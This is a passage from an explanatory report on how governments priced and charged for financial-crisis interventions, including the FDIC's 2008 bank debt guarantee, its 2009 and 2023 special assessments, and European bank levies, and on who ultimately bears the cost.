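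The fixed fee also helped to end the programme. At the height of the panic, 100 basis points was a bargain. As investors regained confidence, more firms found it cheaper to borrow without the guarantee, and the surcharge strengthened that incentive. The number of guaranteed deals fell from 60 in the first quarter of 2009 to eight in the third. The FDIC stopped guaranteeing new debt on 31 October 2009. It kept an emergency facility open for another six months at a fee of at least 300 basis points, but nobody used it.

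### Fees and losses on three guarantees

By the end of the program, 121 firms had issued $618 billion of guaranteed debt, and the FDIC had collected $10.4 billion in fees and surcharges. Six of the firms defaulted, which cost the FDIC $153 million. In one case, employees of a Florida holding company fraudulently passed off a $3 million secured loan as unsecured, which let the company borrow $3.75 million under the 125% cap. The FDIC paid about $3.8 million when the company defaulted.

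The government sold two other broad guarantees during the crisis, with quite different results:

| Guarantee | Largest amount covered | Fees collected | Cost of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank debt (FDIC) | almost $350 billion | $10.4 billion | $153 million |
| Transaction accounts (FDIC) | over $800 billion | $1.2 billion | about $1.5 billion |
| Money market funds (Treasury) | $3.2 trillion | $1.2 billion | $0 |

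The Transaction Account Guarantee Program guaranteed accounts that pay no interest, such as business payroll accounts, without limit. The FDIC wanted to stop small firms from moving this money to banks that looked too big to fail. A participating bank paid 10 basis points a year on balances above $250,000, so a $2 million payroll account cost it $1,750 a year. About 86% of insured banks stayed in the program.

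The FDIC's guarantee of transaction accounts lost money. The initial fee was a tenth of what the FDIC charged to guarantee long-term debt, and bank failures kept rising through 2009. When the FDIC extended the guarantee into 2010, it raised the fee to between 15 and 25 basis points, depending on the bank's risk. Large banks then left at a much higher rate than small ones, which probably made the remaining group riskier. Five bank failures accounted for a little over half of the losses.

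Together, the two FDIC guarantees still produced a surplus of about $9.9 billion. Fees from a few dozen large debt issuers more than covered the shortfall on deposits, and the payroll accounts that the FDIC most wanted to protect were at smaller banks. American Banker reported that by April 2012 the FDIC had moved $2.7 billion of the surplus into the Deposit Insurance Fund and expected to add $5.7 billion. The Fund had already received the surcharges directly, which probably explains part of the gap between these transfers and the full surplus.

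The Treasury's guarantee of money market funds began on 19 September 2008. These funds invest in short-term debt and aim to keep each share worth $1. When Lehman collapsed, the Reserve Primary Fund held $785 million of its debt, about 1.2% of the fund's assets, and the fund's shares fell to 97 cents. Over the next two days, investors withdrew $169 billion from similar funds.

The Treasury promised investors in participating funds $1 for every share they had held on 19 September if the fund's share value later fell below 99.5 cents. Funds paid 4 or 6 basis points a year, depending on how close their share value already was to that threshold. At the lower rate, a $10 billion fund paid $4 million a year. A fund that triggered the guarantee had to close, so managers had a strong reason to support their funds with their own money.

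No fund ever made a claim, partly because of the Treasury's own actions. In January 2009 it bought $3.6 billion of securities that another Reserve fund could not sell. The Congressional Oversight Panel thought the purchase was probably meant to prevent a claim. The Treasury paid about $6.5 million more than the securities' market value at the time, though it expected no loss if it held them to maturity.

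If large claims had come in, the Treasury could not have billed the industry for them. The guarantee relied on the Exchange Stabilization Fund, a reserve of about $50 billion that the Treasury normally uses to trade currencies. In its budget, the government forecast losses of $2.5 billion in 2009, more than twice the fees. Congress required the Treasury to refill the reserve if the guarantee drained it, and banned any further use of the reserve for this purpose. Taxpayers carried the risk, although the fees ended up exceeding the claims.

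### Did the debt guarantee pay for itself?

Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC during the crisis, defended the programme to American Banker, saying that the FDIC used no taxpayer money, charged a fee, and would have billed the industry for any losses. She thought it was a good model for another crisis in which even healthy banks could not borrow. Her defence holds in cash terms, since the FDIC took in far more than it paid out.

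A guarantee is valuable to the firm that buys it even if nobody ever makes a claim. The government made this argument in a dispute with Bank of America. In January 2009 three agencies agreed in principle to cover most of the losses beyond the first $10 billion on $118 billion of the bank's assets. The bank withdrew in May, before signing a final agreement, and at first offered to pay only expenses because the government had lost nothing. The agencies replied that they had stood ready to pay and that this had reassured investors. The bank eventually paid $425 million for the roughly four months before it withdrew.

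The same reasoning applies to the debt guarantee. The FDIC sold insurance against a disaster that did not happen, so the small payout is weak evidence of how much risk it took. If defaults would have cost $0.15 billion in nine out of ten possible versions of that winter and $120 billion in the tenth, the average loss would have been about $12.1 billion, more than the $10.4 billion in fees. The FDIC would have undercharged, but nine times out of ten it would still have finished with a surplus of more than $10 billion. These odds are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but one good outcome is not enough to show whether the price was fair or too low.

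The risk was also concentrated. Citigroup sold $64.6 billion of guaranteed notes with terms of a year or more. If it had defaulted and the FDIC had recovered 60 cents on the dollar, the loss of about $26 billion would have been two and a half times all the fees the programme collected. Citigroup did not default, but it had received $45 billion of capital from TARP and a separate government guarantee on about $301 billion of its assets. The FDIC's losses on debt were small partly because taxpayers had taken on other risks at the same firms.

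### What the guarantee would have cost in the market

Several researchers have tried to estimate the value of the guarantee from market prices. The FDIC's history describes a 2009 study by the economists Acharya and Sundaram, who used credit default swaps. The seller of a swap takes on much the same risk as a guarantor, so the premium is a private price for similar protection. They averaged the premiums on three-year swaps for a sample of banks in November 2008 and called the result the fair price:

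| Country | Fair price, in basis points a year | Average fee charged |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 255.4 | 75 |
| United Kingdom | 109.6 | 133.7 |

At the fair price for American banks, the guarantee on a $1 billion three-year note would have cost about $77 million. The FDIC's proposed flat fee would have raised $22.5 million on that note, and its final fee raised $30 million. The British government added a fixed charge to each bank's typical swap premium in 2007, so riskier banks paid more. This fee was above the estimated fair price for British banks, which suggests that the United States chose to offer a discount and that other governments could choose not to.

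Levy and Zaghini (2011), also cited in the FDIC's history, estimated how much interest six large American issuers would have paid on $184.9 billion of guaranteed bonds without the guarantee. They put the saving at almost $20 billion over the life of the bonds. The FDIC's history compares this with a fee of less than $2 billion, which is 100 basis points on $184.9 billion.

That comparison sets a saving over several years against only one year's fee, but the fee was annual too. The Congressional Oversight Panel found that guaranteed notes with terms of a year or more lasted 2.78 years on average. If the six firms' bonds were typical, their fees came to about $5.1 billion. The programme's totals also show that one year's fee is too low a measure. The $10.4 billion in fees was 1.7% of the $618 billion issued, well above the top basic rate of 1% a year.

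The correction weakens the case that the guarantee was underpriced but does not refute it. The firms saved about four times what they paid in fees, instead of more than ten times. The FDIC's summary is unclear on whether Levy and Zaghini had already deducted the fees. The net gain was about $15 billion if they had not, and almost $20 billion if they had.

The Panel made two estimates of its own. One compared the interest rates on $304 billion of guaranteed notes with those on $7.1 billion of unguaranteed debt that some of the same firms sold over the same year. The guaranteed notes cost firms about 1.5 percentage points less, which saved them $13.4 billion over the life of the notes. The fee on those notes, at 1 percent a year, was about $8.4 billion, so the firms gained about $5 billion. This estimate rests on only three cases of a firm selling both kinds of debt. It also probably understates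 the benefit, because a firm would sell unguaranteed debt only when it could get an acceptable rate.

The other estimate compared the ten largest issuers' guaranteed notes with the same firms' existing unguaranteed debt, using the rates investors demanded when each guaranteed note was issued. The estimated saving was $28.9 billion. The table shows the results for six of the ten firms, with the fee of 100 basis points a year deducted in the last column.

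| Issuer | Guaranteed notes | Rate with guarantee | Rate without | Saving before fee | Saving after fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | $64.6 billion | 1.9% | 5.6% | $6.8 billion | $5.0 billion |
| General Electric | $54.8 billion | 2.3% | 5.3% | $4.7 billion | $3.1 billion |
| JPMorgan Chase | $40.4 billion | 2.7% | 4.5% | $2.2 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | $23.8 billion | 2.4% | 7.7% | $3.7 billion | $3.1 billion |
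| GMAC | $7.4 billion | 2.0% | 17.1% | $3.8 billion | $3.6 billion |
| American Express | $5.9 billion | 3.1% | 4.8% | $0.3 billion | $0.2 billion |
| All ten | $276.0 billion | 2.3% | 5.9% | $28.9 billion | $21.2 billion |

This method may overstate the benefit, because few people were trading the old debt and those who sold in a panic accepted low prices. A reasonable range for the net gain is therefore wide, from about $5 billion to $21 billion.

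The table also suggests that the flat fee favoured the riskiest firms. GMAC, a car lender, gained more than General Electric, although it sold about a seventh as much debt. The FDIC told the Panel that it had considered charging riskier firms more, as it does for deposit insurance, but that it had too little time and that some participants were not insured banks. Its main defence against risk was to exclude weak firms, yet it let GMAC take part even though investors demanded a 17% yield to hold GMAC's existing debt.

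A low fee can still be sensible in a rescue. If the FDIC had charged what investors were demanding in October 2008, banks would have gained little by joining. Part of that market price also reflected fear of a general collapse, which the guarantee helped to remove. A 2017 working paper by Black and colleagues, cited in the FDIC's history, found that the programme reduced the issuers' risk of default, so guaranteeing the debt may have cost the FDIC less than the market price suggested. This justifies some discount, but it does not show how large the discount should have been or justify giving the largest discount to the riskiest borrowers.

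### Who would have covered a shortfall

If the fees had not covered the losses, the systemic risk exception would have required the FDIC to recover the shortfall through a special assessment on all insured banks, including those that had opted out of the guarantee. According to the FDIC's history, holding companies and other participants that were not insured banks would not have paid, although they had issued much of the debt. JPMorgan Chase's bank, for example, issued only $2.0 billion of the company's $42.5 billion, and the parent company issued the rest. The current statute also covers holding companies.

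If Citigroup had defaulted as in the example above, the loss would have exceeded the programme's fees by more than $15 billion. A small bank that had never sold a bond and had left the programme in December 2008 could have had to pay part of the shortfall. The firms that had borrowed cheaply through companies outside the assessment would have paid only their fees, plus any amount charged to an insured bank in the same group.

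The FDIC introduced the April 2009 surcharge partly to compensate insured banks for carrying this risk, and it put the money directly into the Deposit Insurance Fund, where it could help all of them. But the surcharge applied only to new debt, and by then the FDIC had already assessed about two-thirds of the fees it would collect for the guarantee.

GE Capital qualified for the guarantee only because it was affiliated with an insured bank, and the FDIC could not have charged it in a special assessment. Before admitting it, the FDIC therefore obtained a promise from its parent, General Electric, to cover any loss. This put the cost on the group that had benefited, as long as General Electric could pay. But a crisis severe enough to bring down GE Capital might also have left General Electric short of money, and the insured banks would then have had to cover the rest.

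## Who is charged and who bears the cost

If the 2008 guarantee of bank debt had run short, a small bank that had never sold a bond could have had to help pay for Citigroup's default. Most people would call that unfair, though perhaps for different reasons. A firm can be charged for an intervention because it benefited, because it caused the need for it, or because it can afford to pay, and these reasons often justify charging different firms. The firms charged may also not bear the full cost, since a bank can recover part of a levy from its borrowers and depositors.

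### Benefit, fault and ability to pay

Under the benefit principle, a firm should pay in proportion to what it gained from the intervention. This depends on a factual premise, that the firm would otherwise have been worse off, and a moral one, that those who gain from something costly should not leave others to pay for all of it. Robert Nozick attacked the moral premise in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that enjoying broadcasts from a public address system your neighbours set up does not oblige you to spend a day running it. A bank could likewise object that it never asked anyone to rescue a rival's depositors. The objection is weaker for banks than for most firms, because banks chose to do business under a law that already provided for special assessments.

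Under the fault principle, a firm should pay if its own conduct created the need for the intervention and it could have behaved otherwise. Charging such a firm also gives others a reason to be careful. But few firms are at fault in any one crisis, so some people stretch the principle to cover firms that ran the same kind of risk without triggering an intervention. The Independent Community Bankers of America, a trade association for small banks, used this version in its comments on the 2023 proposal. It argued that large banks with many uninsured deposits should compensate the Deposit Insurance Fund for their risk because they most resembled the two failed banks (ICBA 2023).

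Ability to pay can help divide the cost of an intervention within an industry, but it isn't enough to determine which industry to charge. Somebody must cover the cost, and a payment that barely affects one firm's profits may force another to cut lending or even close, adding to the damage the government was trying to limit. It therefore makes sense to collect from the firms that can pay most easily. On its own, however, this reasoning would also justify billing a profitable oil company for a bank rescue.

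The first factor that the statute requires the FDIC to consider is benefit. The FDIC must also consider the state of the economy and the effects on the industry, which amount to a limited test of ability to pay. The statute does not list fault, but it lets the FDIC weigh other factors that it thinks relevant.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a prudent large bank owes $265 million for the rescue of a rival's depositors. It did nothing wrong and can pay, but whether it benefited depends on what would have happened without the rescue. Frightened customers might have moved $20 billion to it from weaker banks, earning it $200 million in a year at 1%. The wider panic might also have cost it $600 million through defaults and falling asset prices. In that case, the rescue left it $400 million better off, which is more than its bill. If the panic would have cost it only $100 million, the rescue left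 it $100 million worse off even before the bill.

Steady deposits do not show whether a small bank benefited when the government protected depositors at other banks. The bank might cite them as proof that it did not need help, but its customers may have stayed because of that protection.

There is some reason to think small banks did benefit. According to the Federal Register notice of the final rule, uninsured deposits funded 27.9% of assets on average at banking organisations with $1 billion to $5 billion in assets, compared with 35.1% at those with more than $250 billion. That gap might justify charging small banks a lower rate, but it doesn't seem to justify charging them nothing.

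Another reason usually given for exempting small banks is that they could not afford the charge, but a better one is that thousands of small bills would have raised little money. The Michigan Bankers Association (2023) called it "untenable" to charge community banks on top of the other pressures they faced, which seems exaggerated for a profitable bank. A bank with $2 billion in assets and average reliance on uninsured deposits would have owed about $1.4 million over two years at a rate of 25 basis points. If it earned 1% a year on its assets, the charge would have taken 3.5% of its profit for those years.

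The firm at fault often cannot pay for the intervention. Chopra (2023) pointed out in *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra, Member, FDIC Board of Directors* that shareholders and unsecured creditors of the two failed banks lost their money, and that the banks' directors and senior managers lost their positions. These losses punished some of the people responsible but did not cover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors. The August 2026 court ruling against Silicon Valley Bank's parent would recover only about a tenth of that cost. A bankrupt AI developer could likewise leave much of the cost of an intervention unrecovered.

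It seems reasonable, then, to apply the principles in order. The government should first recover what it can from the firms at fault, then divide the rest among the firms that benefited, and reduce or postpone any bill that would seriously weaken a firm. The FDIC's approach in 2023 was close to this, but its judgement about who had benefited was open to dispute.

### The dispute over who benefited in 2023

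The FDIC thought large and regional banks with many uninsured deposits had gained the most because they were exposed to a run. Several of them had reported withdrawals soon after Silicon Valley Bank closed, and the withdrawals slowed once the government announced the rescue.

The largest banks replied that they had been in no danger. The Financial Services Forum (2023), which represents the eight largest US banks, estimated that its members would pay about $9.5 billion, or 60%, of the $15.8 billion assessment then planned. It said that these banks had generally gained deposits as customers looked for safety, and that they had provided most of the $30 billion deposited to support First Republic Bank. It attributed the inflows to its members' financial strength and rejected the idea that customers simply thought them too big to fail.

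A member of the FDIC's board accepted the same objection. Hill (2023) explained in *Statement of Vice Chairman Travis Hill on the Special Assessment* that the banks with the greatest outflows and those with the greatest inflows both had high volumes of uninsured deposits, so the amount of these deposits could not distinguish the two groups. The five banks that would pay the most relative to their regular premiums would together pay nearly half of the total, and all five had gained deposits immediately after Silicon Valley Bank failed.

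The FDIC answered in the final rule with figures for the whole first quarter of 2023. Six of the eight largest banks had lost uninsured deposits, one of them nearly 17%, and the other two had gained 2.6% and 2.0%. These figures are consistent with the banks' account, because the quarter included more than two months before the failures and a bank can lose uninsured deposits while its total deposits rise. The FDIC showed that the largest banks fared differently, but not that the rescue had stopped a run on them.

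Small and regional banks drew the opposite conclusion from the inflows. ICBA argued that the rescue had helped large banks by stopping withdrawals and by strengthening the public's belief that the government would bail them out, which brought in new deposits. The Mid-Size Bank Coalition of America (2023), which represents more than 100 banks, also thought the largest banks had benefited most. According to Bloomberg Government's *Banks Brawl Over Refilling FDIC Fund Hit by SVB, Signature Fails* (2023), the coalition reported that mid-size banks had lost eight times more deposits than the largest banks between the last quarter of 2022 and the first quarter of 2023.

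The disagreement is about whether the rescue caused the inflows or reduced them. Deposits started moving to the largest banks immediately after Silicon Valley Bank failed, before the government promised to protect everyone. A promise that calmed depositors at regional banks would have slowed that movement. The inflows are therefore poor evidence that the rescue benefited the largest banks, although they may well show the value of being thought too big to fail. The better argument for charging these banks is that a wider panic would have hurt them too, as in the example of the prudent bank, but deposit figures cannot measure that harm.

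That belief may also affect borrowers. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Harrison (2025) reported that banks with over $250 billion in assets lend out about 54.5% of their deposits, while banks with $10 billion to $250 billion lend out about 76.5%. At those rates, moving $1 billion in deposits from a regional bank to one of the largest would reduce lending by about $220 million. These rates are averages, and banks may lend out a different share of new deposits.

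The Bank Policy Institute (2023) objected that the law makes the FDIC consider every type of firm that benefited, including those that benefited less. Officials had said in March that the rescue was meant to protect the whole banking system, yet the proposal exempted about 97% of insured banks. This is a fair criticism of the FDIC's reasoning, but it does not show that the exemption was unlawful, because the statute requires the FDIC to consider who benefited but not to charge all of them.

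### Whether every uninsured dollar should count the same

Other commenters argued that some uninsured deposits are much less likely to be withdrawn than others. Three custody banks, which hold securities and cash for investors, asked to exclude 75% of their operational deposits from the levy. Clients use these deposits to settle trades and make payments, and cannot easily move them overnight. US liquidity rules require banks to plan for 25% of uninsured operational deposits to be withdrawn in a crisis, compared with 40% to 100% of other uninsured wholesale deposits.

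The FDIC replied that clients would probably reduce their operational balances if their bank got into trouble. That is a good reason to charge for these deposits, but not at the full rate. The special assessment was the same for a bank with $40 billion of operational deposits as for one with $40 billion of other wholesale deposits, although under the liquidity rules the first would expect to lose $10 billion of those deposits and the second at least $16 billion.

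Another 25 commenters wanted to exclude, or treat differently, deposits backed by collateral, mainly those of state and local governments. The FDIC noted that collateral can lose value in a crisis and that banks reported only some types of secured deposits, so it could not treat them all alike. It also noted that pledged assets are unavailable to other creditors, which can increase the Fund's loss when a bank fails. This last point is true, but it has little to do with how much a bank gained from the rescue of others, because it concerns the cost of the bank's own failure.

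Twelve commenters similarly asked the FDIC to exclude deposits that a bank holds for its own parent, subsidiaries or sister companies. The Bank Policy Institute warned that the formula could count some of this money twice. For example, if one bank in a group took $1 billion from customers and deposited it with a sister bank, both would report it. The FDIC answered that it had no clear evidence that such deposits were more stable, and that it could not measure them accurately from existing reports. It added that any exclusion would have raised other banks' bills.

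The FDIC's board adopted the rule by three votes to two, with Hill and Jonathan McKernan against, Reorg reported. The FDIC noted that most commenters had supported the proposal. But ICBA had campaigned for its members to write, and by late July 2023 they had sent more than 80% of the roughly 232 letters, according to ICBA's *80% of FDIC special assessment comment letters from community bankers* (2023). Much of the support therefore came from banks that expected to pay nothing. The American Bankers Association, which has both large and small members, stayed neutral.

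The method may not be used again. Hill now chairs the FDIC, and the Bank Policy Institute (2026) still calls the 2023 rule flawed.

### How banks restated their uninsured deposits

Because the assessment was based on uninsured deposits at a past date, banks could not reduce their bills by shedding deposits, but they could still revise the figure they had reported for that date. Before 2023 that figure had mattered little, and few banks had reason to check it closely. Under the proposed assessment, each $1 billion of uninsured deposits above the deduction would have cost a bank about $2.5 million.

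By early July 2023, 55 banks had restated their uninsured deposits for December 2022, far more than usual, and most had lowered the figure. Bank of America made the largest cut, $125.34 billion, or 14% of the amount it first reported. Huntington Bank cut its figure by 40%. A letter published by Senator Warren's office (2023), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, put Bank of America's saving at $310 million. This is close to the $313 million obtained by applying the proposed rate of 25 basis points to the bank's cut.

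On 24 July the FDIC wrote to banks that some had understated their uninsured deposits in these reports by subtracting deposits backed by collateral or leaving out balances held by their own subsidiaries. Collateral does not make a deposit insured, so a city's $10 million account still counts as $9.75 million of uninsured deposits even if the bank has pledged bonds against all of it. The FDIC told those banks to correct their reports.

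Over the next three weeks 46 banks restated their December figures, mostly upwards. By then 117 companies had restated them at least once, and the net reduction since the original filings was still $281.39 billion (Sagalow and Tariq, 2023, *Banks race to restate uninsured deposit totals after FDIC guidance*). Columbia Bank's figure rose from $2.63 billion to $6.43 billion. Provident Bank first reported more than $5 billion, revised the figure to $4.89 billion in June, and raised it to $5.29 billion after the FDIC's letter. At the rates the FDIC eventually charged, the last change moved Provident from owing nothing to owing about $770,000.

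Bank of America did not plan to change its figure again. A spokesman said the bank had removed internal accounts that it should never have reported. That may be right, and the FDIC's letter named no bank. The restatements show that banks reviewed their figures closely once money depended on them, but not how many were trying to avoid the charge rather than correct honest mistakes.

When a bank lowered its charge by reporting fewer deposits, other banks had to make up the difference. Zions Bancorporation complained to the FDIC that some banks were reducing their reported deposits. The proposed rate implies that the industry's assessment base was about $6.3 trillion in May 2023, and amended reports had cut it to $6.0 trillion by November. With the May base, recovering the $16.3 billion loss would have required a charge of about 25.8 basis points over two years. The FDIC set the charge at 26.9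 basis points, which added about $11 million to the bill for a bank with a base of $100 billion.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Katie Porter thought the FDIC's letter much too weak. They pointed out that the FDIC could fine a bank up to $1 million a day, or 1% of its assets if that was less, for knowingly or recklessly filing a false report. The final rule instead relied on a review of banks' methods. If the review led a bank to correct its December figure, the FDIC would recalculate its bill from the first payment and add interest. Before the last payment, later corrections had restored most of the lost base, bringing the total back to roughly $6.3 trillion.

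### How a bank can pass on a levy

The firm that sends the payment does not necessarily bear its cost. Economists call the final distribution the incidence of a levy, and it depends mainly on who can easily go elsewhere. Suppose a bank with $5 billion of loans and $5 billion of deposits owes $10 million a year. Large companies can borrow from other banks or sell bonds, so the bank can raise their rates only slightly. Households with old mortgages may find it costly to switch. The cost might then fall as follows:

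| Who bears the cost | What changes | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Households with $2 billion of loans | Their interest rate rises by 0.20 points | $4.0 million |
| Companies with $3 billion of loans | Their interest rate rises by 0.05 points | $1.5 million |
| Depositors | They earn 0.01 points less on $5 billion | $0.5 million |
| Shareholders | The bank's profit falls | $4.0 million |

A household with a $200,000 mortgage would pay $400 more a year. The government would still receive $10 million from the bank, and its accounts would not show that customers had paid more than half of it.

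The levy's base also affects who bears the cost. If a bank owes 20 basis points on its current loans, each new $1 million loan adds $2,000 to its bill, which gives it a reason to charge more for the loan or not to make it. Under the 2023 assessment, a new loan added nothing to the bill because the FDIC had fixed the base at December 2022. In a simple model, a bank already charges the prices that earn it the most money, and a fixed bill does not change those prices, so shareholders would bear all of it. In practice, customers might bear some of the cost if the bank had been charging less than it could, or if the payment left it with too little capital to lend as before.

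The FDIC assumed in its earnings analysis that banks would pass none of the cost on through loan rates, deposit rates or fees. It did this to avoid understating the harm to banks, so the assumption is not evidence about who paid. The Bank Policy Institute warned that if the FDIC charged for the deposits of state and local governments, banks might pay less interest on them or stop accepting them. Part of a levy on large banks could then fall on city budgets.

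### What European levies did to borrowers and risk

Many European governments introduced bank levies after the 2008 financial crisis, and economists have studied who bore the cost and whether banks became safer. *Incidence of Bank Levy and Bank Market Power* (Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk, 2017) examines Hungary, which adopted an unusually heavy levy in 2010. Larger banks paid an annual levy of about 0.5% on most of their assets, several times the rate of the FDIC's 2023 assessment. For several years Hungary based the levy on 2009 balance sheets, so a bank could not reduce its bill by lending less.

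Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk compared what Hungarian banks charged different customers before and after the levy, and found that banks had passed much of the burden to those least able to leave, mainly households with existing loans. Loan contracts often allowed the bank to change the interest rate, and many households could not easily refinance. The levy may not explain the whole increase in charges, because a severe crisis over foreign-currency mortgages was also putting pressure on banks at the time. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt the simple model's prediction that a levy on a fixed past base has little effect on prices and leaves the cost with shareholders.

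From 2011 Germany charged banks a levy on their liabilities, excluding equity and customer deposits, with an allowance of €300 million that exempted most small banks. *Taxing Banks* (Buch, Hilberg and Tonzer, 2016) compares banks that had to pay with banks that did not, before and after the levy began. The paying banks lent less and offered higher interest rates on deposits. Since customer deposits were exempt, banks probably competed harder for them. Some depositors may therefore have gained, while borrowers had less access to credit. The levy raised less than the government had expected, and most of the money came from large commercial banks and the central institutions that serve savings and cooperative banks.

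The German levy, like many others, was partly meant to discourage banks from relying on borrowed money. To test whether this worked, *Can Taxes Tame the Banks?* (Devereux, Johannesen and Vella, 2019) compared banks across the European Union that became subject to levies with banks that did not. The levied banks borrowed less and used more of their shareholders' money, which made them better able to absorb losses, but they also moved into riskier assets. The first effect was clearly larger for banks that already had plenty of capital, but the two cancelled out for banks with little capital, which are the most likely to need a rescue.

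Capital rules help explain why. Regulators compare a bank's equity with its assets, giving risky assets more weight. Suppose a bank has $5 billion of equity and $50 billion of risk-weighted assets, so its ratio is 10%, the lowest it is willing to accept. To reduce its levy, it replaces $1 billion of debt with equity, and the ratio rises to 12%. It can then move into riskier assets with higher returns until its risk-weighted assets reach $60 billion and the ratio is back at 10%. The bank now has less debt, but the regulators' measure of its safety has not improved.

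More recent work suggests that the effect on borrowing also depends on other taxes. Most countries let companies deduct interest, but not dividends, from their taxable profits, which favours debt. *Interactions Between Bank Levies and Corporate Taxes* (Bremus, Schmidt and Tonzer, 2020) finds that levies reduced EU banks' reliance on debt between 2006 and 2014, but less so where corporate tax rates were higher, and had no significant effect where the rates were very high. *On the Incidence of Bank Levies* (Kogler, 2019) finds that EU banks raised lending rates in response to the levies, especially where a few banks dominated the market, while deposit rates hardly changed.

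These findings suggest that American borrowers probably bore some of the 2023 assessment. The organisations that paid it held most of the industry's assets, which left many large borrowers with few alternatives among banks that did not pay. A small business could more easily turn to an exempt community bank. But the sums were small compared with the European levies. The FDIC's earnings analysis covered 111 paying organisations with $19.5 trillion in assets. If those organisations had recovered the whole $16.3 billion evenly across their assets over two years, the cost would have been about 4 basis points a year, or $120 on a $300,000 mortgage. Ordinary movements in interest rates would have hidden an increase that small, so nobody is likely to find out how much of the assessment customers paid.

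## Collecting before or after the emergency

The timing of a levy matters as well as its size, because a charge that a firm can easily absorb in a good year can hurt it badly in a bad one. An advance levy, such as the FDIC's regular premiums or the guarantee fees of 2008, takes money from firms before anyone knows which will fail. A later levy, such as the special assessment of 2023, recovers money the government has already spent.

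### What each timing does well

Suppose an industry has ten equal firms, and one of them fails after ten years, costing the government $10 billion. If each firm has paid $100 million a year, the money is ready, and the failed firm has contributed $1 billion of it. If the government charges afterwards, the nine survivors pay about $1.1 billion each and the failed firm pays nothing.

The gap widens if an advance levy rises with risk. If regulators had judged the failing firm five times as risky as each of the others and charged it accordingly, it would have paid about $3.6 billion and the others about $0.7 billion each. The higher charge would also have given the firm a reason to become safer. But regulators have to recognise the risk early enough to charge for it. According to the FDIC's *Deposit Insurance*, a chapter of the agency's history of the 2008 crisis, the ratings that determined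 large banks' premiums often changed too slowly as those banks deteriorated.

An advance levy has its own costs. Over the ten years, each firm in the example has an average of $500 million in the fund. If the firm could have earned 8% on that money and the fund earns 4%, the firm loses $20 million a year. The emergency may also never come, or may cost $3 billion or $40 billion instead of $10 billion. A government that charges afterwards can match the bill to the actual loss, although this can take years, as the changing estimates after 2023 show.

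Critics of advance levies also argue that a standing fund encourages recklessness, because firms and their lenders know that rescue money is available. The timing of the levy seems to matter less than they suggest, since lenders care whether the government will protect them, and a legal power to bill the industry later can reassure them almost as much as a full fund. Rules that make lenders take losses first are a better safeguard against recklessness than waiting to collect the levy.

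The main drawback of charging afterwards is that the surviving firms have to pay when they may be at their weakest. Economists call a charge that rises in bad times procyclical. The FDIC faced this problem in 2009, even though it had been collecting in advance since the 1930s.

### How the Deposit Insurance Fund ran short in 2009

The Fund entered the crisis with too little money, partly because Congress had stopped the FDIC from charging most banks. From 1996 to 2006 the FDIC could not collect premiums from sound, highly rated banks as long as reserves stood at 1.25% of insured deposits or more. At any given time, at least 90% of insured institutions paid nothing. Deposits kept growing, and reserves fell from 1.33% of insured deposits to 1.21%. The restriction also prevented risk-based pricing for most of the industry during prosperous years, when banks could most easily have paid.

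Between 2008 and 2013, 489 banks failed. The balance of the FDIC's Deposit Insurance Fund fell from $52.8 billion in March 2008 to minus $20.9 billion at the end of 2009. The FDIC still had cash, because the balance also subtracts expected losses on banks that have not yet failed, which had reached $44 billion. But its cash and Treasury securities had fallen from over $53 billion to just under $30 billion in the year to June 2009, and it expected that from early 2010 it would need more than it had.

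The FDIC first raised premiums, then imposed a special assessment of $5.5 billion in June 2009. It was meant to keep the Fund's balance above zero, whereas the 2023 charge was tied to a particular rescue. A bank with $10 billion of assets and $800 million of core capital owed $4.6 million, or 5 basis points of the difference. Insured banks together lost $3.7 billion that quarter, and would have made a small profit without the assessment if they recorded all of it in the same quarter. The Fund's balance was already negative by 30 September, the day the FDIC collected the money.

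The FDIC had first planned a larger charge. It reduced the charge partly because Congress had raised the agency's Treasury borrowing limit from $30 billion to $100 billion, and temporarily to $500 billion. The higher limit let the FDIC collect less from banks during a recession.

When the FDIC needed cash later that year, it told banks to prepay their regular premiums for the last quarter of 2009 and the next three years, rather than imposing another special assessment. It collected $45.7 billion on 30 December. Banks recorded the payment as an asset and counted it as an expense only as each quarter's premium fell due, so it did not immediately reduce their profits or capital. They also held more cash than usual, on average 8% of assets compared with 5% before the crisis, so the FDIC expected little effect on lending.

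The prepayment gave the Fund cash but did not raise its net worth, because the FDIC owed the banks three years of insurance in return. The Fund's balance was still minus $20.9 billion a day after the money arrived. In effect, the banks had lent to the Fund without interest. The FDIC preferred this to borrowing from the Treasury, partly because banks would eventually have had to repay the Treasury with interest. But banks gave up whatever they could have earned on the money, which they paid about a year and a half early on average. At the 0.25% the Federal Reserve was paying on reserves, that was roughly $170 million. The same method would cost banks much more when interest rates are high.

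The FDIC later found that the Fund would have needed reserves above 2% of insured deposits before each banking crisis between 1950 and 2010 to stay positive without sharp increases in premiums. It adopted 2% as a long-term goal. In September 2026 the Fund was about $55 billion short of that goal, yet the FDIC had already proposed cutting premiums. There may be good reasons for the cut, but the years before 2006 show how easily a quiet period can leave an advance fund too small.

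### Who pays on the first day

A government that plans to charge an industry afterwards still needs cash immediately, often far more than it will eventually lose, because it has to pay creditors before it can sell the failed firm's assets. Huther (2024) calculated in *The FDIC's unusual loan from the Federal Reserve* that Federal Reserve loans connected with the three large bank failures of 2023 peaked at more than $225 billion. The FDIC's Deposit Insurance Fund had $128 billion in assets at the start of that year. The loss on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, two of the three, was only around $20 billion.

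The FDIC can first spend the Fund's cash and sell its Treasury securities. It can also borrow up to $100 billion from the Treasury, and more from the Federal Financing Bank, a lender within the Treasury. In the early 1990s it borrowed as much as $15 billion from the Federal Financing Bank and repaid it all by August 1993. If the FDIC uses its main Treasury credit line, it must agree on a repayment schedule with the Treasury, and banks repay the loan through assessments.

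Whether taxpayers bear any of the cost depends partly on interest. Suppose the Treasury borrows at 4% to lend $10 billion, and the industry repays $2 billion at the end of each year for five years. Interest on the unpaid balance comes to $1.2 billion. If the levy recovers only the original $10 billion, taxpayers lose that $1.2 billion, even though the government can say it got all its money back. Charging the industry 4% would cover the Treasury's borrowing cost but would not compensate taxpayers for the risk that the industry will be unable to pay. Charging 6% would bring in another $0.6 billion to compensate them for that risk.

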